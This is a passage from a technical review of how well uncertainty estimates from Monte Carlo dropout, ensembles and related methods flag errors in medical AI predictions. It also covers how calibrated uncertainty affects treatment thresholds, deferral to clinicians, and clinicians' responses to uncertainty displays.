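The table gives the correlation between uncertainty and absolute error, using Pearson correlation in the first two columns and Spearman in the last two. The target is the region the radiation is meant to treat.

| Method | Voxels outside the target (Nguyen and colleagues) | Voxels inside the target (Nguyen and colleagues) | All voxels (Tan and colleagues) | Patient averages (Tan and colleagues) |
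|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Several networks | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Evidential network | not tested | not tested | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Dropout's uncertainty was almost unrelated to the error inside the target but correlated moderately with the error elsewhere. The evidential network was best at ranking voxels, while the group of five networks was best at ranking patients.

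A correlation across voxels can come entirely from differences within each patient. Suppose that in every patient, a method gives 90% of voxels a sigma of 1 and the other 10%, near the edges of the radiation beams, a sigma of 3. The sigmas are exactly right for half of the patients, but errors are twice as large everywhere in the other half. With bell-shaped errors, the correlation across all voxels is 0.46, about the same as dropout's outside the target. Every patient has the same average sigma, so a doctor could not use the method to identify the patients with less reliable predictions.

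The number of voxels also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Voxels from one patient share the same anatomy and scan, so 14 million voxels provide only 100 data points for ranking patients. With 100 patients, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.81.

Nguyen and colleagues also rescaled each method's sigmas to match the errors on 40 validation patients. They multiplied dropout's sigmas by 2.26 outside the target and by 0.60 inside it, so a single factor for the whole body would have been wrong in both places. The factors for bagging were much closer together, at 2.19 and 1.90. Dropout's factors may differ more because its sigma tends to grow with the output, and the target receives the highest doses. After rescaling, about 71% of errors were smaller than one sigma with either method, so coverage alone would not have shown that bagging ranked the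 errors better.

To rank patients, researchers have to reduce each patient's voxel uncertainties to one number. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues tried several ways of doing this for 236 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. They used the Dice score to measure how well the network's outline of each tumour overlapped with the reference outline, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The average uncertainty over the whole brain had almost no correlation with the Dice score, but the average inside the predicted tumour was clearly higher for poor outlines. They counted a Dice score of 0.7 or less as an error, which applied to 17% of patients. With that cutoff, a poor outline had a higher uncertainty than a good one 95% of the time.

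Tumour size may explain part of both results. A large tumour has a long, uncertain edge, which raises the average uncertainty across the whole brain, but large tumours are usually easier to outline well. A small tumour is mostly edge, which raises the average uncertainty inside it, and small tumours tend to have low Dice scores. Ranking the patients by predicted tumour size alone, for comparison, would show how much the uncertainty estimates add beyond size.

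### Errors at the edge of a tumour

*An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty–Error Correlation* (Saumya B, 2025) looked at single pixels instead, using 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients with brain tumours. The network outlined the tumour in each test image 50 times with dropout on, and Saumya B correlated the variance at each pixel with whether the prediction there was wrong. Across four versions of the training data, the average correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.38 for all pixels and from −0.001 to 0.046 for pixels on the edge of the predicted tumour.

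The variance did locate the tumour's edge, averaging 0.059 there and 0.0034 over the whole image in the network trained on unaltered images. Only about 1.7% of pixels belonged to tumours, so separating the area around the tumour from the easy background could produce a modest overall correlation. But the variance gave almost no information about which edge pixels the network got wrong.

This may not mean that the variance was a bad estimate. The edge of the predicted tumour is where the predicted probability crosses 50%. If the probabilities are accurate and all the edge pixels are close to 50%, each has about an even chance of being wrong, so no uncertainty estimate can rank them. Saumya B suggests trying entropy instead, but entropy would also be nearly constant at such an edge. Saumya B also appears to have split the data by image rather than by patient, so some test images probably came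 from patients in the training data.

### When the uncertainty repeats the prediction

For a yes-or-no prediction, the entropy of the average probability depends only on that probability and is highest at 50%. Disagreement between dropout passes affects this entropy only if it changes the average. Studies that use it therefore show mainly that predictions near 50% are often wrong, which should also be true of an ordinary network with reasonable probabilities.

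In one of the clearest successes with this measure, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a network that checks outlines of the prostate and six nearby structures (*Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation*). It is meant for radiotherapy in which staff adjust the plan while the patient lies on the treatment table, so checks have to be fast. The network labels the outline in each image slice as acceptable or in need of revision. On 7,076 outlines from 31 test patients, 93.9% of its labels were correct, and accuracy fell as entropy rose.

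Yan and colleagues then chose an entropy threshold for each structure, above which a person would review the outline. They set the thresholds on validation patients so that the network would catch 98% of the faulty outlines it handled alone. The accuracies they report imply very different results for different structures:

- For the cauda equina, a bundle of nerves at the base of the spine, the threshold sent 9% of outlines for review, and these contained about 65% of the network's errors.
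- For the prostate, it sent 3% for review, which contained about 20% of the errors.
- For the urethra, it sent none, although 8% of the labels were wrong.

Catching every faulty prostate outline in the validation patients took a much stricter threshold, with a person reviewing every outline for which the network's confidence was below about 98.5%. This threshold also caught every faulty outline in the test patients, but it sent 34% of the outlines for review.

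Yan and colleagues created the faulty outlines artificially by shifting, enlarging, shrinking or roughening approved outlines by about two pixels (6 mm), and they used the same method for training and testing. Real mistakes may look different, so the results show only that dropout works for the kinds of error the network trained on.

MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, report one of the few tests with real outcomes for individual patients. They predicted four outcomes of radiotherapy for head and neck cancer at one Dutch hospital. They tested predictions of difficulty swallowing six months after treatment on 241 patients. Removing the half with the most uncertain predictions raised accuracy from 80% to over 90%, both for dropout and for an ensemble of ten networks. Predictions of dry mouth, two-year survival and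 tumour control were also more accurate in the more certain half.

However, only 22% of the patients had difficulty swallowing, so predicting "no" for everyone would have been right 78% of the time. The more certain half is probably mostly patients with a low predicted risk. If so, a doctor learns from the uncertainty that low-risk predictions are usually right, which is already clear from the predicted risk. A stronger test would check whether, among patients with the same predicted risk, the more uncertain predictions were wrong more often.

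*Multimodal Deep Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Radiation Pneumonitis Risk Prediction* (2026) reports the same link for lung inflammation after radiotherapy. Patients with intermediate predicted risks had the most uncertain predictions.

The glioma study shows that uncertainty can carry almost the same information as the prediction. One task was to predict whether a tumour had lost two pieces of chromosome (1p/19q co-deletion), as it had in 25 of 230 test patients. The network was right for 90% of patients, but its average accuracy across the groups with and without co-deletion was only 56%. These figures imply that it recognized only about three of the 25 co-deleted tumours and that nearly all of its errors were missed co-deletions. When the network predicts an intact tumour, higher entropy means a higher predicted chance of co-deletion. A wrong prediction had higher uncertainty than a right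 one 84% of the time, almost the same as the 85% chance that a co-deleted tumour had a higher predicted probability of co-deletion than an intact one.

Disagreement between passes could add information that entropy doesn't capture. Suppose two chest X-rays both have an average predicted probability of 90%, but the passes range from 88% to 92% for one and from 60% to 100% for the other. Both predictions have the same entropy, but the wider range marks the second as less reliable. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) reports that disagreement flagged predictions that looked confident but were prone to error, in a network trained on 137,593 chest X-rays to recognize eight conditions.

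In the glioma study, however, disagreement alone was worse than entropy at finding errors in predicted co-deletion (68% against 84%) and tumour grade (70% against 78%). MacRae and colleagues found disagreement unstable, because it is a small difference between two entropies and random variation between passes can easily obscure it.

### Confident errors

Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SECURE-AI*, tested dropout on a network that detects coughs, which doctors can count to follow lung disease. They used 12,161 recordings that people had made on their own devices, 22% of which were coughs. With 20 passes per recording, the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.451 for wrong predictions and 0.571 for right ones. Accuracy was 78.2% on all the recordings but 60.4% on the half with the lowest entropy, so it must have been about 96% on the other half.

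Solkhan and colleagues attribute this to errors on which all the passes agree. Suppose someone recites the alphabet and five passes give probabilities of 97%, 98%, 96%, 98% and 97% that the sound is a cough. Every pass is wrong, but the entropy is only 0.13 and the disagreement is close to zero. A muffled cough might get probabilities of 40%, 65%, 55%, 70% and 45%, with an entropy of 0.69.

The passes can all give the same wrong answer because they use the same learned weights. If the network has learned to treat any short, sharp burst of sound as a cough, many of its units will respond to that pattern, and switching off a few at random leaves enough to give the same answer. Training corrects this only if it includes similar sounds that are not coughs. Solkhan and colleagues note that speech and household noise are largely absent from the data used to train cough detectors. They listened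 to 186 false alarms and found that 61% involved speech. The disagreement between passes was nearly zero for both right and wrong predictions.

This explains why dropout failed to flag the errors, but not why wrong predictions had lower entropy than right ones. The decision threshold may explain that. The network labelled a recording a cough only if its predicted probability of a cough was above 70%. Entropy is highest at 50%, and the network labelled recordings with that probability "not a cough", which was usually right because most recordings were not coughs.

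The reported accuracy figures support this explanation. They imply that the network labelled about 4,400 recordings as coughs, half of them wrongly, and about 7,700 as other sounds, 6% of them wrongly. If all the predicted coughs had lower entropy than most of the other recordings, the most confident half would contain every predicted cough and about 1,700 other recordings, and its accuracy would be 62%, close to the 60.4% that Solkhan and colleagues observed. So the entropy may have done little more than separate predicted coughs from everything else. Measuring each prediction's distance from the 70% threshold, or ranking the predicted coughs separately, would have been a fairer test.

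Solkhan and colleagues also rescaled the network's probabilities and chose a new threshold. Keeping only the most confident half of the rescaled predictions then raised accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, so the network's probabilities did contain useful information about its errors.

Another measure, the Mahalanobis distance, worked better for identifying false alarms. It measures how far the network's internal representation of a recording is from the average for correctly detected coughs, giving less weight to directions in which real coughs vary a lot. A false alarm was farther from that average than a real cough 86% of the time. A cut-off that kept 90% of the correctly detected coughs removed about two-thirds of the false alarms.

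Solkhan and colleagues chose that cut-off by looking at the test results. When they chose one using the other half of the recordings, the system detected 71% of all coughs in that half but only 21% in the test half. They conclude that such thresholds do not carry over between datasets. Overfitting is a more likely explanation, because they had calculated the average cough from the same recordings they used to choose the cut-off. The coughs in those recordings had an average distance of 30.8 from that average, and new coughs had an average distance of 44.7. A distance of 30.8 suggests a representation with about 950 dimensions, and fitting that many dimensions to about 1,900 coughs would by itself put new coughs at a distance of about 44. Choosing the cut-off on a third set of recordings would probably have avoided most of the problem.

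### Dropout, ensembles and altered inputs

Ensembles of separately trained networks often do somewhat better than dropout on clinical data. In MacRae and colleagues' study, the ensemble's certainty matched its accuracy most closely across the four outcomes, and dropout was only slightly worse. In the glioma study, neither method was consistently better.

Networks trained separately also tend to disagree more than dropout passes do. In *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025), the average disagreement was 0.013 for an ensemble and 0.002 for ten dropout passes. This difference does not show which method finds more errors.

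In some published ensembles, the networks also disagree partly because their training data differed. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) points out that medical imaging researchers often build ensembles from the networks left over from cross-validation, each trained on a different part of the data. These networks may disagree about a rare condition because some were trained on fewer examples of it, even if networks trained on all the data would agree. The same applies to Nguyen and colleagues' 24 networks. This disagreement is still partly useful, since a prediction that depends heavily on which patients were in the training data deserves less trust.

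Test-time augmentation changes the input instead of the network. It repeats the prediction on slightly altered copies of the scan, such as rotated or flipped ones, and measures how much the results vary. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compares it with dropout on four datasets, using two, four or six predictions per image and two measures of uncertainty. In all 24 comparisons, augmentation was better at identifying images with errors. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) suggests a reason. Dropout tends to mark large regions as somewhat uncertain, while augmentation produces strong disagreement at boundaries and thin structures such as blood vessels, where many errors occur.

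The advantage did not carry over to MacRae and colleagues' outcome predictions. For difficulty swallowing, augmentation made the predictions worse, and its uncertainty estimates had mixed results. Their networks combined scans with planned radiation doses and clinical records. Adding slight noise is realistic for a scan, less so for a dose plan, and not at all for a record of the tumour's stage.

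Where dropout is placed also matters. In the October 2026 comparison, dropout only near the output was worse than dropout throughout the network, while dropout only in the deepest layers was often better. This fits Verdoja and Kyrki's advice to keep dropout away from the last layer when outputs vary widely.

More training data did not generally reduce dropout's uncertainty in MacRae and colleagues' study. When they retrained each network on growing numbers of patients, accuracy improved, but entropy stayed about the same or rose slightly. The disagreement measures fell only for the ensemble's dry mouth predictions. The chest X-ray study, however, reports that dropout's uncertainty followed the network's performance as the training set grew, so the effect of more data differs between tasks.

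Averaging dropout passes can also improve the predictions themselves. Hoebel, Lemay and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging deep learning to infer continuous predictions from ordinal labels*, averaged 50 passes to score breast density and the severity of knee arthritis and of eye disease in premature babies. The averages agreed more closely with detailed reference assessments than single predictions did, but this does not show that the spread of the passes identifies wrong predictions.

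### Forests and patient records

Studies of patient records often use random forests but rarely test the forests' uncertainty estimates. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* compares a dropout network with several simpler models, including a random forest. The forest was significantly more accurate than the network, but the paper reports uncertainty results only for the network.

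Discarding the most uncertain 30% of the network's predictions raised accuracy on the rest above 95%. The most uncertain third of predictions contained 60% of the errors, and its error rate was about twice that of the least uncertain third. But if the thirds were equal in size, the least uncertain third contained about 30% of the errors and the middle third only about 10%. In that case, the network was wrong more often when it was most certain than when it was moderately certain, so a doctor could not assume that its most certain predictions were the most likely to be correct.

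Patient records also differ between hospitals in ways a model may not detect. Barreñada and colleagues based their synthetic ovarian-tumour patients on records from Leuven, Malmö and Rome. The blood marker CA125 was missing for 18% of patients in Malmö, 30% in Leuven and 53% in Rome. The median tumour volume was about 98 ml in Malmö and 150 ml in Rome.

Missing values can hide that a patient is unfamiliar. Software often fills them in with a typical value or an estimate from the patient's other measurements. If a patient's CA125 level is extreme but unmeasured, the model receives an ordinary value instead, so neither dropout nor tree variance can reflect the extreme one.

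### New hospitals and unfamiliar scans

A model is safe at a new hospital only if its uncertainty rises enough when its errors do. In the glioma study, uncertainty helped find errors in patients from new collections of scans. But the study had no comparison group from the training collections, so its results do not show whether uncertainty was higher for the new patients.

*Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging* tested networks on 353 patients from a different hospital with meningioma, another type of brain tumour. The median Dice score with dropout was 0.92, not significantly different from the score at the original hospital. This is good evidence that the outlines remain accurate elsewhere, but because error did not increase, it provides little evidence about whether the uncertainty estimates would detect an increase.

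In tests on artificial data in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, neither dropout nor any of the other neural-network methods consistently became more uncertain for unfamiliar cases. In drug screens, uncertainty estimates detected data from a new measurement technology more reliably than data from new cell lines measured in the usual way.

Forests may be more useful here as separate detectors. *Random forest-based out-of-distribution detection for robust lung cancer segmentation* (2025) describes a forest that detects unfamiliar scans from the internal features of a network that outlines lung tumours. It did this much better than the network's own confidence. At a threshold with 95% sensitivity, its false-positive rate was near zero in the test with kidney cancer scans and below 1% in the test with healthy pancreas scans. Scans of patients with blood clots in the lungs were harder, because they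 show the same part of the body and the network sometimes outlined tumour-like structures in them. The forest still flagged most of these scans as unfamiliar.

This forest learns to separate familiar scans from unfamiliar ones, so its performance on a new kind of scan may depend on which unfamiliar scans it was trained on. It does not use tree variance or predict residuals.

### Which errors the estimates can find

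Dropout can find some of the errors on cough recordings but misses others. When background noise or low volume obscured a cough, the predicted probabilities were less extreme and the uncertainty was moderate to high. When the network mistook counting or silence for a cough, the uncertainty was low. Dropout therefore gives some warning about ambiguous inputs but little about unfamiliar inputs that resemble the network's training data.

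The other studies largely fit this pattern. Dropout did well when the errors came from familiar borderline cases, such as slightly misplaced organ outlines or patients at intermediate risk. It also helped when researchers measured uncertainty in the part of the image where errors could occur, and when some cases were much harder than others. It was least useful for pixels on the edge of a predicted tumour, which may all be about equally hard.

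Some errors fit neither category. Of 176 recordings that Solkhan and colleagues reviewed as missed coughs, 30% were clear, ordinary coughs that most dropout passes classified as something else.

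## What does calibrated uncertainty change in a treatment decision?

Sigma changes a treatment decision when it moves the estimated chance of benefit across the threshold at which the treatment is worth its harms. Ranking patients by uncertainty is enough to decide whose predictions to review first, but deciding whether to give a drug requires sigma to be roughly the right size, at least for patients near that threshold.

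### The treatment threshold

*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* traces the treatment threshold to Pauker and Kassirer, who described it in 1975. They asked how likely a disease has to be before treating the patient is as good a choice as not treating. The same reasoning works for a drug that may or may not help. Let $p$ be the chance of a useful response. In the notation of *The threshold model revisited*, the expected utilities of the two choices are

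$$EU_{\text{treat}} = p\,U_1 + (1-p)\,U_2 \qquad\qquad EU_{\text{no treatment}} = p\,U_3 + (1-p)\,U_4$$

A utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Here $U_1$ and $U_3$ apply to a patient who would respond, with and without the drug, and $U_2$ and $U_4$ apply to a patient who would not. The benefit to a responder is $B = U_1 - U_3$, and the harm to a non-responder is $H = U_4 - U_2$. The two choices are equally good when

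$$p = \frac{H}{H+B}$$

If the benefit of treatment is four times the harm, the threshold for treating is 20%. The threshold is lower for a severely ill patient, who has more to lose from going untreated. It also depends on how much weight each patient gives to side effects.

### Two drugs for one patient

Suppose a response above 1.5 is useful. A model predicts a response of 1.2 for drug A, with a sigma of 0.2, and 0.9 for drug B, with a sigma of 0.8. Drug A has the higher prediction, but the cutoff for a useful response is 1.5 sigmas above it, so with normally distributed errors the chance of a useful response is 7%. For drug B, the cutoff is only 0.75 sigmas above the prediction, and the chance is 23%. If a drug needs at least a 20% chance of a useful response to be worth giving, only drug B qualifies.

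The table shows what happens to these chances when the stated sigmas are wrong.

| Stated sigmas | Sigma, A / B | Chance, A | Chance, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.2 / 0.8 | 7% | 23% |
| Half the right size for B | 0.2 / 0.4 | 7% | 7% |
| Half the right size for both | 0.1 / 0.4 | 0.1% | 7% |
| A quarter of the right size for both | 0.05 / 0.2 | almost 0% | 0.1% |
| Same for both, right on average | 0.58 / 0.58 | 30% | 15% |

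If only B's sigma is half what it should be, correcting it removes the difference between the drugs. If both sigmas are too small by the same factor, B still has the better chance after correction, but neither drug reaches the threshold. Picking the best of several drugs therefore requires the ratios between their sigmas to be right, and deciding whether the best one is worth giving also requires the sigmas to be the right size.

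The fourth row is realistic for Monte Carlo dropout, because its sigmas were about a quarter of the right size in the main comparison on unseen cell lines. Tree variance was about 27% too small in the same comparison, which would put drug B at 15%, also below the threshold.

In the last row, both drugs get the same sigma, chosen so that the average squared z-score is 1. The shared sigma passes a check of average calibration but reverses the choice of drug, because A now looks twice as promising as B. A model used to choose between drugs needs a separate calibration check for each drug.

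The shape of the error distribution matters less here. With the heavier-tailed t distribution (six degrees of freedom) and the same sigmas, the chances would be 6% and 20%.

Iversen and colleagues give a real example of the same reversal. For one leukaemia cell line, their ensemble predicted a weaker average effect for the drug fingolimod than for another drug, but a higher chance of a response above 1.5. They measured each response relative to the drug's own average, so a response above 1.5 meant the cell line was more sensitive to the drug than about 93% of cell lines, but that response may still be too weak to help a patient. They chose the example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

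Sigma makes no difference in some decisions. If the benefit equals the harm, the threshold is 50%, and with symmetrical errors the chance of a response above 1.5 exceeds 50% whenever the prediction is above 1.5. Sigma also makes no difference if every extra unit of response is worth the same amount, because the expected benefit then depends only on the average response, so drug A is better. For a patient far from the cut-off, sigma matters little. With a prediction of −1, the chance of exceeding 1.5 is below 0.1% whether sigma is 0.4 or 0.75.

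### When the model predicts a probability

Many clinical models predict the probability $p$ of an event, and any interval around that prediction describes uncertainty about $p$ itself. If nobody can find out more before deciding, the width of this interval doesn't affect the best choice. The expected utilities of treating and not treating are both linear in $p$, so only the average value of $p$ matters. A patient whose risk is certainly 30% should therefore get the same treatment as one whose risk is equally likely to be 10% or 50%.

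A patient's average risk estimate across refitted versions of a model can differ from the original model's estimate. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The original model estimates his risk at 5.1%. Refitting it on many resamples of its training data gives a skewed range of estimates with an average of 4.7%. Based on that average, he would decide against the biopsy. This difference matters only when a patient's estimated risk is very close to the threshold.

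The width is more useful for deciding whether to seek more information. Riley and colleagues suggest calculating how much of the distribution lies on each side of the threshold. A split of 60% to 40% may justify finding out more before acting. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* makes a similar point about statins, which doctors typically consider when the ten-year risk of heart disease reaches 10%. An interval from 30% to 95% is very wide but leaves the decision unchanged, while the narrower interval from 5% to 30% includes the threshold.

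### Ordering another test

A test is worth ordering only if its result could change the treatment. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes two cut-offs for this choice. The doctor neither tests nor treats if the probability of disease is below the test threshold, treats without testing if it is above the treatment threshold, and tests if it is between the two.

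Suppose, as in the two-drug example, that a drug's benefit to a responder is 4 and its harm to a non-responder is 1, and that a perfectly accurate test subtracts 0.5 on the same scale. If $p$ is the patient's chance of responding, testing is worth $4p - 0.5$, because only responders then get the drug. Treating without a test is worth $4p - (1-p)$, and doing nothing is worth 0. Testing is the best option when $p$ is between 12.5% and 50%. The patient's chance of responding to Drug B is 23%, so the doctor should test. If the estimated sigma is half what it should be, the chance appears to be 7%, and the doctor neither tests nor treats.

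*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that a single confidence score isn't enough, because the right action depends on the kind of uncertainty. It recommends more data or an expert's opinion for epistemic uncertainty, and says doctors have to accept and manage aleatoric uncertainty. But a test that measures something new, such as a mutation missing from the model's inputs, can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. A doctor deciding whether to order the test needs to know whether it can narrow the range of likely responses, and neither dropout nor tree variance estimates that.

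### What deferral costs

A deferral system passes uncertain predictions to a clinician. If a hospital has time to review a fixed share of cases, it needs only uncertainty estimates that rank them well. If it wants to promise a maximum error rate among the cases it doesn't review, it also has to set a cut-off using held-out patients. In both cases, review helps only if the clinician does better than the model on the deferred cases.

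Trying to catch every faulty outline can add a lot of review work. In Yan and colleagues' study of organ outlines, raising the target from catching 98% of faulty prostate outlines to catching all of them increased the share needing review from 3% to 34%. Given the size of their test set, that means going from less than one image slice per patient to between six and seven, which someone has to check while the patient lies on the treatment table. Yan and colleagues call the extra work modest, and it might be smaller in practice because half of their test outlines were deliberately faulty.

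Deferral also affects some patients more than others. Riley and colleagues expect less certain estimates for people whose characteristics were rare in the training data. They cite a study by Fanconi and colleagues that predicted the need for acute care among patients starting chemotherapy and set aside anyone whose uncertainty interval included a risk of 20%. The model's predictions were less certain for Black patients than for Asian or white patients, so a deferral rule based on interval width would send more Black patients to a clinician. A careful review would benefit them, but a delay or a hurried guess would leave them worse off. When models predict drug response, deferral may also remove many of the tumours most sensitive to a drug.

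A model can also be set to withhold predictions for patients unlike those it was trained on, but this works only if sigma is larger for unfamiliar patients. In the drug-response models, when both screens used the same measurement technology, a cell line from the other screen had a larger sigma than a familiar one only about 60% of the time. If the sigmas in both groups follow bell curves with equal spread, a cut-off that excludes 5% of familiar cases would exclude only about 10% of new ones.

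### How clinicians respond to a deferral

Simulations of deferral usually assume that clinicians decide as they would have without the model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* with 259 clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure. Each clinician assessed nine patient records for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and chose treatments. They assessed the first three records without AI. For the other six, a random half of the clinicians saw all the model's predictions, while the rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions known to be mostly wrong.

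The table shows the results for the conditions where the model was mostly wrong.

| What clinicians saw | Correct diagnoses | Missed diagnoses | False diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 39% | 27% |
| Wrong predictions | 56% | 44% | 43% |
| Deferral message | 64% | 46% | 21% |

(The last two columns give the shares of patients with and without the condition.)

Deferral brought accuracy almost back to its starting point, but clinicians made different mistakes. Suppose half the patients have the condition, and a missed diagnosis is four times as harmful as a false one. The average harm per diagnosis is then 1.03 with deferral, which is lower than with wrong predictions (1.10) but higher than without AI (0.92). The rise in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but missed treatments also rose by 35%, a statistically significant increase.

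Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the condition was absent, although everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that they understood it did not mean this. Clinicians may also have paid more attention to the conditions for which they could still see a prediction. The three cases without AI always came first, so fatigue or practice could explain part of the difference between those cases and the ones with AI. The comparison between the two AI groups doesn't have this problem.

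The study probably overstates how much deferral helps. Jabbour and colleagues picked the hidden predictions by hand, and only about 10% of them were right. No uncertainty estimate could be expected to find such a group, because if it did, reversing those predictions would make about 90% of them right. A real system would mostly hide borderline predictions, many of which are correct.

### Showing the uncertainty

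*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues) reports a randomized trial of Monte Carlo dropout. Thirty pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each one. Half had advice from an ordinary AI display, and the other half also saw a histogram of predictions from 50 dropout passes. Each pharmacist completed 100 checks with AI and 100 without.

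| Situation | No AI | AI advice alone | AI advice with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rightly approves | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| AI rightly rejects | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| AI wrongly rejects | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| AI wrongly approves | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All checks | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

(Percentages are correct decisions by the pharmacists. The "No AI" column repeats their results for correctly and wrongly filled bottles.)

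Lester and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty display protected pharmacists against wrong approvals, but the evidence is very thin. Each pharmacist saw only two wrong approvals, so the difference between 83.3% and 76.7% is two decisions, 25 correct out of 30 versus 23. The clearer effect is that pharmacists who saw the histogram rejected more bottles, whether or not the bottles were correctly filled.

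Whether the uncertainty display helps overall depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with an unnecessary rejection. The trial contained far more errors than a real pharmacy would. Suppose 1.5% of bottles are misfilled, the dispensing error rate that Lester and colleagues cite, and the AI is right 98.46% of the time, as their model was before they lowered its accuracy for the trial. If pharmacists behaved as they did in the trial, the display would prevent between six and seven missed errors per 10,000 prescriptions and cause about 490 more unnecessary rejections. That is about 75 unnecessary rejections for each extra error caught, which could be worthwhile for a dangerous drug but not for a mild one.

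Pharmacists with the uncertainty display were also faster, taking 4.8 to 7.6 seconds across the four situations, compared with 5.1 to 9.3 seconds for the group without it. But the group with the display was about seven years younger on average, which may explain some of the difference.

Other studies provide stronger evidence that clinicians like uncertainty displays than that the displays help. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed AI outlines of infected tissue on MRI scans. With uncertainty shown, their average trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds, and they rated the quality of the outlines higher. Greater trust and faster review are improvements only if physicians still catch the AI's mistakes, which none of these three measures tests.

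In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw predicted blood-cell types with uncertainty scores. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The study had no comparison without scores, so it can't show whether the scores made this agreement more or less common. Some of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty by design, so an expert who trusted the scores would have had good reason to accept them.

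Research on AI advice in general suggests that a wrong uncertainty estimate would influence decisions. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists with deliberately wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where the trainees had classified the scan correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that clinicians often couldn't reliably tell correct AI recommendations from incorrect ones.

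A randomized study registered at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) addresses the question more directly. It is designed to test whether adding 95% intervals to AI predictions improves diagnosis in patients with chest pain or breathlessness.

### Is an imperfect sigma better than none?

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) notes that many systems compute a probability but report only the more likely answer. A doctor who sees only that answer can't tell a prediction of 51% from one of 99%. Even a sigma with the wrong scale could help the doctor decide which predictions to check first, if it ranks errors well.

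Patients may also want to know how uncertain a prediction is. Riley and colleagues quote a member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, whose family had heard that the patient had a "70% chance of survival". This person thought that knowing how uncertain that figure was might have changed the treatment and would have let the family weigh its side effects. But Riley and colleagues don't recommend telling every patient. A 70% chance already expresses uncertainty, and an interval around it can be hard to understand and may cause anxiety.

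A more serious objection to dropout and forest estimates is that they can give false assurance. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions and 100 are wrong. A hospital flags the 100 most uncertain, and 20 of those are wrong, twice the average rate. The error rate among the other 900 is 8.9%, only slightly below the overall 10%. Suppose also that clinicians would have caught half of all the errors without any flags. If they now catch every flagged error but check unflagged predictions less carefully, they will catch fewer errors overall than they would have without flags once they miss more than 50 of the 80 unflagged errors, which means catching less than 37.5% of them.

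Using an imperfect sigma in addition to normal checking is therefore easier to justify than using it to check less. Using it to calculate the chance that a drug will work is much harder to justify. In the two-drug example, a doctor with no sigma would know that drug B's chance was unknown, while a doctor with a dropout sigma a quarter of the right size would see a chance of 0.1% and probably rule the drug out.

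### What reporting standards ask for

According to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, the DECIDE-AI reporting guidelines require researchers to document how they communicate an AI system's uncertainty to its users. This lets readers criticize the display, but a study could describe its display fully and still use standard deviations that are too large or too small.

Riley and colleagues recommend that clinical prediction models indicate the uncertainty of their predictions, alongside the information set out in TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for such models. They also argue that reviewers using PROBAST, a tool for judging prediction studies, should rate a model at high risk of bias if its estimates are very uncertain, especially if it has not been well validated in new patients.

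Two well-known calculators that estimate outcomes after a traumatic brain injury differ in whether they report uncertainty. CRASH gives an interval with its estimate, for example 59% with a range of 48% to 69%, while IMPACT gives only the estimate. Most published models also don't include what another hospital would need to calculate the uncertainty, such as the refitted versions of the model.

The CRASH range is a confidence interval, so it doesn't show whether the model's predictions are accurate for patients at a new hospital. Finding that out requires comparing the predictions with those patients' actual outcomes.

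### How many patients a check needs

If a method's true coverage is 90%, the observed coverage in $n$ independent patients has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{n}}$$

If prediction intervals have a true coverage of 90%, the standard error of the observed coverage is 2.1 percentage points with 200 patients, so the observed coverage will usually be between about 86% and 94%. With 20 patients in a subgroup, the standard error is 6.7 points.

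Twenty patients are too few to reliably detect even a serious problem. If 90% intervals cover the true value for only 80% of patients in a subgroup, misses are twice as common as stated, yet there is still a 21% chance that at least 18 of the 20 intervals will contain the true value. False alarms are common too. A subgroup with the correct 90% coverage has a 13% chance of showing 80% or less, and among ten such subgroups, there is a 76% chance that at least one will.

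A hospital needs about 320 patients to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 85% coverage from 90% in a two-sided test at the 5% level. If a tumour type makes up a tenth of all patients, the hospital would need about 3,200 patients in total to run this check on that type alone.

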